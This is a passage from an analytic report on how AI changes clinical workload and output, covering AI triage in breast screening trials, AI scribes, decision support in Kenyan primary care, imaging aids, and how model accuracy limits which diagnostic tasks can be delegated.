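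Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the 76 would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The next rounds of screening should help show how many were worth finding early.

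The score threshold that worked well for choosing how many radiologists read a scan would have been far too low for deciding which women to recall for more tests. Radiologists recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI group, and automatically recalling everyone with a Transpara score of 10 would have more than tripled recalls. Radiologists were supposed to recall the 655 women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

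### Mammograms that nobody reads

Lång and colleagues' data also suggest what would happen if the AI cleared low-risk women by itself. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group at that stage, 30,464 had low-risk scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found cancer in six of them, or about one for every 5,000 mammograms they read. Without those reads, the total saving in reads would have been about 81% instead of 44%, but up to six of the 244 cancers would have been missed at that screening.

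Between 2022 and 2024, the AITIC trial in Córdoba put the mammograms of 31,301 women through both ordinary double reading and a process using the AI model Transpara. In the AI process, Transpara classed low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports that this process needed 63.6% fewer reads than double reading and found 15.2% more cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women instead of 6.3).

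However, it also recalled 14.8% more women (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%) and failed its noninferiority test for recalls. Allegretto's news report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly says that it passed. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more women. Removing the human reads of low-risk mammograms can't have caused this, because a woman whose mammogram nobody reads is never recalled. The extra recalls must come from the remaining third, where radiologists saw the AI's findings. If Córdoba still had no arbitration, any suspicion the AI raised in one reader was enough for a recall, whereas in MASAI a consensus meeting could prevent it.

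The effect on cancer detection and recalls also depended on the type of image. On ordinary mammograms, the AI process found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. On digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, neither changed much. The reduction in reads was similar for both types, at 62.1% and 65.5%, so the AI's role largely determined how much work was saved.

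ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI process missed 11 cancers. In about ten of these cases, only one of the two ordinary readers had seen anything wrong. The company adds that Transpara is not currently approved in Europe or the United States to clear women without a radiologist.

The Norwegian study that Yao and Chae describe tested a similar rule on 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the AI scored as high risk, they would have done about 70% fewer reads and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening found.

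### Transpara in five arrangements

Transpara has also been used as an extra reader in Germany and as an aid to both readers in an earlier Córdoba study. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women and also sent every mammogram with a Transpara score of 10 to the consensus meeting. They calculated what would have happened if Transpara had replaced one of the radiologists.

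| Transpara's role | Study | Human reads | Cancers found | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to both readers | Elías-Cabot and colleagues | 0% | +54% | +13% |
| Extra reader | Lehnen and colleagues | +7% | +9.5% | +22% |
| Second reader (simulated) | Lehnen and colleagues | −40% | +5% | +2% |
| Sorter, and aid to readers | MASAI | −44% | +29% | +8% |
| Sole reader of low-risk cases, and aid for the rest | AITIC | −64% | +15% | +15% |

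The German read counts are estimates in which each case discussed at a consensus meeting adds three reads, one for each person there. Using Transpara as an extra reader raised the number of cases at these meetings from 1,403 to 2,264 but added little to the total number of reads. Using it as the second reader would have raised the number of cases to 1,848 while removing half of the initial reads.

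In the table, workload goes from a small increase to a reduction of nearly two-thirds as the AI takes over more of the reading. Detection rose in all five arrangements, but neither detection nor recalls depended in any obvious way on how many human reads remained.

Differences between software versions don't explain much here, because all the studies used version 1.7 or a close variant. ScreenPoint Medical told Lehnen and colleagues that the version they used, 1.7.3, has the same algorithm as the one in MASAI. Differences between countries are a bigger problem. With ordinary double reading, radiologists recalled 1.9% of women in MASAI, the Swedish trial, 4.5% in the German study and 4.8% in AITIC, the Spanish one. Swedish radiologists, who recall fewer women, may respond to the AI's marks differently from Spanish radiologists. MASAI also included women from the age of 40, while the Córdoba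 programme invites those aged 50 to 69.

The studies also had different designs. MASAI was randomised. AITIC and the German study compared two processes for the same women, which removes differences between groups. Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared women screened with AI to similar women screened earlier, so other changes in the meantime could have contributed to their 54%. The table therefore doesn't show that an aid to both readers finds the most cancers. The comparison within the German study is the fairest, because the women, mammograms and scores were the same in both roles.

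That study also shows why the AI's errors matter more in some roles than in others. Transpara scored 13 of the 115 cancers below 10 or failed to mark the right location. These errors did no harm when Transpara was an extra reader, because radiologists had caught all 13 cancers. But four of the 13 scored 7 or less, and screening would have missed them if mammograms with such scores had gone unread. Three of those four were triple-negative, an aggressive type, while all nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found were of a slower-growing type. Four cancers are too few to estimate a rate, but the total number of cancers detected would not show whether a programme was finding more slow-growing cancers while missing aggressive ones.

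### Other models and the pooled evidence

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared roles for a different product, Lunit's Insight MMG, at a single threshold. The figures come from *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the review of ways to integrate the technology:

| Readers | Initial human reads | Cases for consensus | Cancers per 1,000 women | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
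| Two radiologists | – | – | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and AI | −50% | −21% | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and AI | 0% | +38% | 4.84 | 3.10% |

The same results from the same model halved radiologists' initial reads when AI replaced one of two radiologists, but left them unchanged and added work to the consensus meetings when AI was used alongside both. The second radiologist found only 0.14 more cancers per 1,000 women. With AI as the only reader, detection was 4.43 per 1,000 and recalls fell to 1.55%. The model was therefore accurate enough for any of the three roles, and the choice of role determined how much work was left for radiologists.

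The review pools 13 studies with about a million examinations. Overall, AI changed neither detection (a ratio of 1.01) nor recalls (1.00), but the average for recalls hides large differences:

| Role | Initial reads | Ratio of cancers found | Ratio of recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | −19% to −70% | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |
| Second reader | −23% to −50% | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
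| Aid to readers | 0% | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |

In this table, triage covers both sorting mammograms and leaving low-risk ones unread. The workload pattern matches GEMINI and the Transpara studies. The table is weaker evidence about detection and recalls, because each role involved different products, countries and thresholds, and most of the studies were simulations on old images. The triage studies also tended to set their thresholds to keep detection the same, so a ratio close to 1 shows that the researchers met that target but is little evidence about triage itself.

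The review's warning that replacing the second reader may simply move work to arbitration seems too pessimistic. Arbitration rose by 305% in Marinovich's study, but from only about 5% of cases. Per 1,000 women, 2,000 initial reads and 50 arbitrations become 1,000 initial reads and 200 arbitrations. Total reads, including arbitration, fall by 41% if one person arbitrates each case and by about 26% if three do. Arbitration could still become the bottleneck if only a few senior radiologists are allowed to do it.

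The rule for disagreements can matter even more than the number of arbitrations. In a German simulation, hospitals would recall every woman whom either the AI or one radiologist found suspicious. The recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%, but the number of cancers found stayed the same. This is an upper limit, since the simulation left out the consensus meeting that would normally reject many of these cases, and the local recall rate was already unusually high.

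An AI could also take over arbitration. A British study by Imperial College London, Google and others tried this on the mammograms of 50,000 women. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* reports that the AI did about as well as human arbitrators and that the total workload fell, although more cases needed arbitration. This work will feed into EDITH, a trial at 30 British sites that will compare different AI tools. If the sites use the tools in the same way, EDITH could provide the missing evidence on how much the choice of model matters within a role.

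Results from routine use tend to look better than those from trials. In the Danish capital region, which uses AI routinely in screening, reads fell by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, and detection rose by about one cancer per 1,000 women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled five such non-randomised studies and found a 22% increase in detection (confidence interval 8% to 37%). Three randomised or paired trials showed a 13% increase (interval from 17% fewer to 55% more). Ciurescu and colleagues point out that confounding would produce this pattern, for instance if programmes that adopt AI improve in other ways at the same time.

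### Screening with a single reader

Most of these savings depend on there being a second reader to remove. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The same workflow can therefore look very different depending on where a programme starts:

| Workflow | Reads per 100 women | Compared with two readers | Compared with one reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI's sorting rule | 107 | −46% | +7% |
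| AITIC's rule | 73 | −64% | −27% |
| AITIC's rule, but one reader for the rest | 36 | −82% | −64% |

These figures leave out consensus meetings. An American clinic that adopted MASAI's rule would do more reads than before, because it would have to add a second reader for the highest-scoring mammograms. It might still find more cancers. To save reads, it would have to leave some mammograms unread, which would give the AI more authority than it had in MASAI.

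The evidence on this is thin. The review includes two American studies. In a 2019 simulation by Yala and colleagues, an AI cleared 19% of 26,540 mammograms without a radiologist. Detection hardly changed (from 6.52 to 6.48 cancers per 1,000 women), and the recall rate fell from 7.15% to 6.43%. A newer model might clear more, because Yala's model was early and its threshold was chosen to avoid clearing any cancer that the radiologists had found in a separate set of images.

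The other study, by Letter and colleagues, compared radiologists' results on tomosynthesis images before and after they began seeing an AI's marks on them. The radiologists still read every examination. Cancer detection rose from 5.86 to 7.31 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance, and the recall rate was about the same.

### Fewer reads and fewer hours

None of the workload figures above measures time. Lång and colleagues estimated the time saved by assuming that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. At that rate, the 48,444 reads saved across the whole MASAI trial come to about 970 hours, or six months of one person's work. The trial lasted 20 months and involved 16 radiologists, so each would have saved about three hours a month, or six if the AI had sorted every woman's mammogram. This fits the Norwegian estimate of a low to moderate effect on total workload.

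The reads that are removed may also be quicker than the ones that remain. In Aberdeen, an arbitration takes about twice as long as an ordinary read, so a workflow that replaces reads with arbitrations reduces reading time by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of reads. However, nearly two-thirds of the extra reviews in GEMINI's live workflow took less than 30 seconds, because the senior readers could often see at once that Mia had flagged something harmless.

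AI can also save time without removing any reads. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in the German screening programme. According to the 2026 review, the median reading time in PRAIM was 39 seconds with AI and 67 seconds without. If that held for every mammogram, it would save about as large a share of reading time as MASAI's 44%. But the study was not randomised, and normal mammograms are quicker to read than suspicious ones, so some of the difference may come from which images were in each group.

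Recalls can use up some of the saved time, because each recalled woman needs more images, a radiologist to read them, and sometimes a biopsy. In AITIC, the AI process saved nearly 40,000 reads, or about 800 hours at 50 reads an hour. If each of the 220 or so extra recalls took a radiologist an hour, they would use up more than a quarter of the saving. That work would also be done in the hospital clinic, which in some programmes has different staff and a longer queue than the screening unit.

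The main change women notice may be getting their results sooner. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that AI could cut the time to notify women in Grampian from 14 days to 3. As with chest X-rays, a woman with a suspicious result would get her diagnosis sooner only if the clinic could also see her sooner.

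## What is gained when AI assists clinicians and the pathway stays the same?

In breast screening, AI saved work mostly by making some human reads unnecessary. An assistive AI leaves every case with a clinician, so it can raise output only by helping clinicians finish cases faster. It may also improve care or make the work less tiring without changing how many patients a clinic sees.

### AI scribes

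An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a note for the medical record. The clinician then checks, corrects and signs the draft. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, is the largest study so far. Before adopting a scribe, the American clinicians in the study spent 2.7 hours on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, so even a partial saving could matter.

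Two randomised trials have measured how much of this time a scribe saves. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports on 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who spent two months using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, using a rival called Nabla, or working as usual. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX was only 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance.

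Because both products had the same role, this comparison comes close to testing the capability explanation, which most trials don't do. It doesn't settle much, because the confidence intervals overlap, so Nabla may not have saved more time, and the doctors rated the two products as similar. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits. If Nabla's entire saving came from those visits, it cut note-writing time in them by roughly a third, so regular users might save more than the average suggests.

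In the other trial, summarised in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, 66 practitioners in two states started using an AI scribe at randomly assigned times. With the scribe, they spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes (interval 10 to 33). They also seemed to do half an hour less work outside clinic hours, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed the top 3% of daily observations.

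Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got an AI scribe. They compared changes in the adopters' work with changes among colleagues without one. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. They also completed 0.49 more visits a week (interval 0.17 to 0.81), an increase of 1.7%. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to adopt, so adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the analysis couldn't adjust for.

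Clinicians' work in the record outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. Some single hospitals report better results. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports that after-hours charting fell by up to 16.6% at one American health system, but "up to" means this was the best result rather than the typical one.

Most of these figures come from the record software's own logs. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026) describes a Singapore study that instead put observers in the consulting room. Across nine clinicians and 169 consultations, documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. Total time per patient barely changed (13.7 minutes without the scribe and 13.2 with it), but clinicians made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%. A study this small could have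 missed a saving of a minute or so, but the results suggest that clinicians spend some of the time saved on documentation with the same patient.

### Could the saved time have held more visits?

Sixteen minutes is 3.3% of eight hours. Adopters in the American study were seeing 28.2 patients a week, and 3.3% of that is 0.9 visits. They added 0.49 visits, about half the number that could have fit in that time.

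The same calculation gives very different answers for different groups of clinicians. Advanced practice clinicians are nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

| Adopters | Minutes saved on documentation, per 8 scheduled hours | Extra weekly visits that time could hold | Extra weekly visits completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0 | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Primary care | 26.9 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
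| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Advanced practice clinicians | 27.6 | 1.8 | 1.94 |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 1.7 | 1.02 |

The figures in the third column are high estimates, because each extra visit also adds record work outside scheduled hours. Adopters did about 3.5 hours of this work for every eight scheduled hours. Including it lowers the figures by about 30%, which brings the figure for the whole group to 0.65 visits.

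Primary care clinicians saved more than twice as much time as medical specialists but added fewer visits. Even the upper end of their confidence interval, 0.83 added visits, is well below the number that would have fit in the time saved. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may spend the saved time on other record work, such as patients' messages and test results. This can't explain much in primary care, where total time in the record fell by 25.0 minutes, almost as much as documentation time did. The time must have gone to something the software doesn't log, such as talking to patients or taking a break.

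The difference is likely because specialists had free slots and primary care clinicians didn't. Adopters in primary care were already seeing 36 patients a week, compared with 25 in the specialties. None of the five health systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and Rotenstein and colleagues think the extra visits may have filled time already available. However, the subgroup results are exploratory, and the surgical estimate could easily be zero.

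Better scheduling would have helped only a little. If adopters had filled all the saved time with visits, the number of visits would have risen by about 3% instead of 1.7%, still far below the 40% in Rangpur.

If a scribe had removed documentation altogether, adopters could have fitted in up to about 30% more visits. Eight scheduled hours took them about 11.5 hours in total, including work in the record outside clinic hours, and 2.7 of those hours went to documentation. The 30% figure is an overestimate because clinicians do some of their typing while the patient is talking. A better model could achieve only part of this gain as long as clinicians have to read and correct every draft.

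In a Massachusetts programme, an AI drafted each note, and a remote human scribe, rather than the clinician, reviewed it, finalised it and put it in the record. According to I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025), clinicians' after-hours work rose by 32% in the first ten days, but by day 50 it was 42% below its starting level. Their billed work was up 12.1% by then (interval 5.7% to 18.9%).

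This gain is much larger than the one in the five-system study, which fits the idea that checking uses up most of what a scribe could save. The comparison is rough, because only 66 of 181 eligible clinicians volunteered, and they tended to have more patients than the others. The figures also leave out the human scribes' hours. A clinic would have to compare the cost of those hours with the value of the extra work, as Rangpur would with its camera operators.

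### Billed work and visits

The Massachusetts figure is measured in relative value units, which American insurers use to set payment according to how much work a service involves. Physicians can bill more units without seeing more patients. A study of 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found that scribe adopters billed 5.8% more units a week than other physicians but had only 2.8% more visits. Units per visit therefore rose by about 2.9%, which accounts for half of the increase.

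A Jay Holmgren, who led the study, says it is unclear whether physicians were providing more care or coding it differently. A fuller note can justify a higher charge for the same consultation. In the two-state trial, diagnostic billing codes became more accurate with the scribe, which gives some support to the coding explanation. If that is right, half of the 5.8% gain benefits the hospital's accounts but not patients on a waiting list. Insurers didn't reject more of the adopters' claims, so the extra charges don't seem obviously unjustified.

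The 2.8% increase in visits at UCSF is larger than the 1.7% increase across five health systems, but the two estimates aren't independent because UCSF was one of the five. Physicians at UCSF also chose whether to adopt the AI.

### Scribes in a department with a queue

No published trial seems to have changed appointment schedules to use the time a scribe saves. The nearest evidence comes from an emergency department, where patients are already waiting and a clinician who finishes early can call the next one.

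Great Ormond Street Hospital led an evaluation of the AI scribe TORTUS at nine NHS sites in London, covering more than 17,000 patient encounters. Health Innovation East Midlands reports that appointments became 8.2% shorter on average, and that emergency clinicians at St George's Hospital saw 13.4% more patients per shift. TORTUS's own company page, *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen*, reports a saving of 47 minutes per shift at St George's, based on 24 clinicians and 4,664 encounters. The York Health Economics Consortium did an independent economic analysis of the emergency data, according to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

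The increase in patients is nearly eight times as large as the 1.7% in the American study, partly because the scribe saved about three times as much time and probably partly because another patient was always waiting. I'm inclined to trust the direction of this result more than its size, since it comes from one department. Even when clinicians work faster, the department as a whole may not treat people faster, because patients may still have to wait for a scan or a bed.

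The 8.2% time saving would be harder to use in booked clinics. With 20-minute slots, it amounts to less than two minutes per patient. A manager would have to combine the savings from 12 appointments to fit in one more, or shorten every slot and accept that some consultations would overrun.

### Decision support in Kenyan primary care

Unlike scribes, which are meant to save time, decision support is mainly meant to improve clinicians' decisions, so we shouldn't expect it to increase output much. One of the largest trials of decision support took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there are seen by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and often have no senior doctor to consult.

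Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. AI Consult read the record as the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice about diagnosis and treatment, which the officer could ignore.

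The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or coming to harm. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic, for example, supplying 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's.

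The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a halving of the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. This range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the records found clearer improvements. With AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. These ratings probably overstate the improvement in care, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, and reviewers would then be partly grading the AI's writing. Correct antibiotic use, malaria prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure did not differ detectably between the groups.

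The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, though consultations tended to run slightly longer with AI, so each officer saw patients at about the same rate. Preventing failures could free some capacity because patients who get better don't come back, but five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would save at most about half a percent of visits.

In one of the trial's safety checks, reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red signal. They rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the reviewers considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Since the advice was nearly always sound, most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow it fully. A more accurate model could therefore have improved few of these cases.

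With an earlier version of the tool, the problem was instead that clinicians had to ask for help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied 258,106 visits to the same clinics in 2024, when AI Consult was a button in the record. Over eight months, its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits, helped by repeated training and support from colleagues. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar.

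Relying on clinicians to press a button for advice is risky, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to press it. Obong'o and colleagues recommend against this, and the version in the trial ran automatically. The automatic version showed the advice to every officer in the AI group, but officers could still ignore it.

Clinicians disagreed about whether the earlier version slowed them down. Nine thought it could lengthen consultations, because it needed detailed notes and sometimes a better internet connection than they had. Thirteen said it reduced the time they spent asking colleagues for a second opinion. If they were right, the 11-minute figure misses part of the benefit, because it doesn't include their colleagues' time.

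### Reading images and drafting reports

An imaging aid can shorten a radiologist's work by finding or measuring something, or lengthen it by marking things that the radiologist then has to check. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because somebody has to work out which detections are real. Three of the radiologists in the Glasgow chest X-ray trial had the same complaint.

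*Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time* (Hall, 2026) describes a large study in Rotterdam that compared 19,190 chest CT scans from before the hospital introduced lung nodule software with 20,133 scans that radiologists read with the software. The adjusted median reporting time fell by 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. A radiologist who read only such scans, and saved this much time on each one, could report about 17% more of them in the same number of hours.

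The average combines a 25% time saving for specialists in chest imaging with a saving of only 2.6% for general radiologists. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the software and its fit with the workflow explain the difference. Whatever the reason, a hospital where general radiologists read most chest scans should expect almost no time saving from the same model.

It's also doubtful that the software caused the whole reduction. The largest saving, from 28.5 to 16.8 minutes, was on scans that the machine times to the patient's heartbeat. Doctors usually order these to look at the heart or the aorta, so it's hard to see how a tool for lung nodules could save nearly 12 minutes on each. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of cases or the way radiologists wrote their reports. The times also come from system logs, which can't separate reading from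 interruptions, and the study didn't measure how complex the scans were.

Tools that draft the report avoid some of the checking problem because they replace writing that the radiologist would otherwise do. Langlotz compares them to scribes, because the radiologist starts with a draft instead of a blank page. Imaging Technology News reports that Rad AI's software, which writes the summary section of a report from the radiologist's dictation, saves about an hour per nine-hour shift. If radiologists filled that hour with more scans, output would rise by about 12%. The one-hour figure is for the company's own product, so a hospital should measure the saving itself before planning a rota around it.

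### Does a clinician with AI beat the AI alone?

Most studies of assistive AI compare a clinician who has it with one who doesn't. This shows whether the tool helps, but finding out whether the clinician adds anything to the AI requires a comparison with the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, made both comparisons with data from two earlier experiments, in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI.

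Each judgment's score measures how close the stated probability was to the truth. If *p* is the probability that the clinician or the AI gives for a disease, and *y* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, the score is 1 − (*p* − *y*)². A clinician who says 70% when the disease is present gets 0.91, and one who says 20% gets 0.36.

The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the clinicians' unassisted average score and the AI's score closed with assistance. In the first row, for example, the gap was 0.0231 and assistance raised the clinicians' score by 0.0056, closing 24% of it.

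| Setting | Reads | Clinician with AI, compared with clinician alone | Clinician with AI, compared with AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no patient history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 | 40% |
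| Melanoma, AI prediction | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI prediction with explanation | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 | 68% |

In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted ones but lower than the AI alone. The improvement over unassisted clinicians was statistically clear in only four. Radiologists used less than half of what the AI could have added, consistent with the experiment where 227 radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's output. Clinicians judging melanomas used much more of it. Adding an explanation didn't help them, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

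The scoring method probably favours the AI. Models routinely produce probabilities, while doctors normally decide whether to act. A doctor who makes good decisions can still score poorly if they are bad at saying whether the chance of disease is 20% or 35%. The experiments also used a fixed question, but a radiologist in a hospital has to notice things that nobody asked about. Some clinicians judged the same case more than once, so the first look may have influenced the second.

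Research outside medicine has found a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI's performance alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

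*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives figures from an earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, which Emanuel and colleagues cite. Adding AI improved people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations where they were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better.

The newer analysis also found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The allocation explanation predicts this, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the comparison is exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality.

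### Benefits other than extra visits

A tool that adds no visits may still be worth buying. The main argument for scribes is that they make clinicians' work less exhausting. In the UCLA trial, work exhaustion on a scale of 0 to 4 fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, relative to usual care. In the two-state trial, a combined score for exhaustion and detachment from other people fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale.

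The time saved doesn't seem to explain the fall in burnout. DAX saved no measurable time at UCLA, but its users' exhaustion fell at least as much as that of Nabla's users. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that the modest savings are unlikely to account fully for the fall in burnout found in other studies. Perhaps listening to a patient is less tiring when clinicians don't have to remember everything for the note. But clinicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have just received a tool they wanted may report feeling better for a while.

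In a commentary on the five-system study, researchers at the insurer Kaiser Permanente argue that filling the saved time with appointments could be a mistake. Health systems that rely on extra visits to pay for scribes "risk squandering the benefits of time savings", according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. The researchers suggest counting better staff retention and fewer costly errors as part of the return.

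Retention would eventually affect output too. Suppose a health system has 100 clinicians and takes six months to replace one who leaves. Each departure it prevents saves half a year of one clinician's work, or 0.5% of the system's yearly capacity. Preventing three or four departures a year would add about as many visits as the 1.7% increase in the American study. It is unknown whether scribes prevent departures, because the UCLA trial lasted two months and the two-state trial less than six, too short to show who would leave.

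The argument for decision support depends on it improving decisions at a low price. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does. Even a real improvement in decisions would therefore have only a small effect on average outcomes.

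A small effect could still be good value. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, or $40 per 1,000 patients. If it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000, the cost would be $8 per failure prevented. Spending on antibiotics was also $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, which would more than cover the model's running cost. These figures exclude the cost of building the tool, training staff and maintaining the electronic records it depends on, and the true number of failures prevented could be zero.

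## How good must a model be before a task can be handed to it?

When a model finishes cases by itself, nobody catches its mistakes, so a health service can safely hand over only the cases in which the model is reliable enough to work unsupervised. Rearranging the work does not remove this limit. If managers let a weak model send people home, they must either accept that it will miss a lot of disease or set the model's threshold so cautiously that it clears almost nobody.

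### The rule-out threshold

The usual way to delegate a diagnosis is to let the model rule disease out. People it clears leave the specialist's queue, and everyone else stays. Four steps give the share who can leave:

1. Decide the lowest acceptable sensitivity, which fixes how many people with disease the service is prepared to send home.
2. Find the operating point at which the model reaches that sensitivity.
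3. Read off its specificity at that point.
4. Put both figures into this formula, where *e* is the eligible share and *p* is the fraction of eligible patients who have the disease:

share leaving the queue = *e* × [(1 − *p*) × specificity + *p* × (1 − sensitivity)]

Suppose 1,000 patients are all eligible and 100 of them have the disease. Model A has an AUROC (the chance that it scores a diseased patient above a healthy one) of 0.90, and model B has an AUROC of 0.95. We can calculate specificity from AUROC if we assume that the scores of healthy and diseased patients form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the curves' centers, in standard deviations, is then *d* = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Specificity at 99% sensitivity is Φ(*d* − 2.33), which gives 30% for model A and 50% for model B.

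At that setting, each model clears one person who has the disease. Model A also clears 273 healthy people, and model B clears 450. The table also includes results for a looser and a stricter requirement, and converts the shares into output gains using the formula for a saturated clinic.

| Lowest acceptable sensitivity | Diseased people sent home | Cleared by model A | Gain with A | Cleared by model B | Gain with B |
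|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 515 | 106% | 682 | 214% |
| 99% | 1 | 274 | 38% | 451 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 91 | 10% | 200 | 25% |

The models differ by only five points on the usual measure of accuracy, but the better one produces at least twice the gain at every setting. A small improvement on that measure can therefore matter a great deal to a clinic that delegates tasks to a model.

With model A, relaxing the required sensitivity from 99% to 95% raises output by more than switching to model B does, but it also leads to four more missed patients per 1,000. People choose this requirement, and they may set it higher for a model than for a specialist. *Advancing skin cancer detection through deep learning* cites reviews in which clinicians who examined patients in person with a magnifying instrument had 96% sensitivity for skin cancer at 80% specificity.

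A model that detects most cancers may still rule out few harmless lesions. One example is DermaSensor, a device that American primary care doctors can use on suspicious skin lesions. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, its sensitivity was 95.5% in its main trial, but its specificity was only 20.7% to 32.5%. If a clinic used it to decide who needed a specialist, at least two-thirds of the people with harmless lesions would still be referred.

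### Normal chest X-rays

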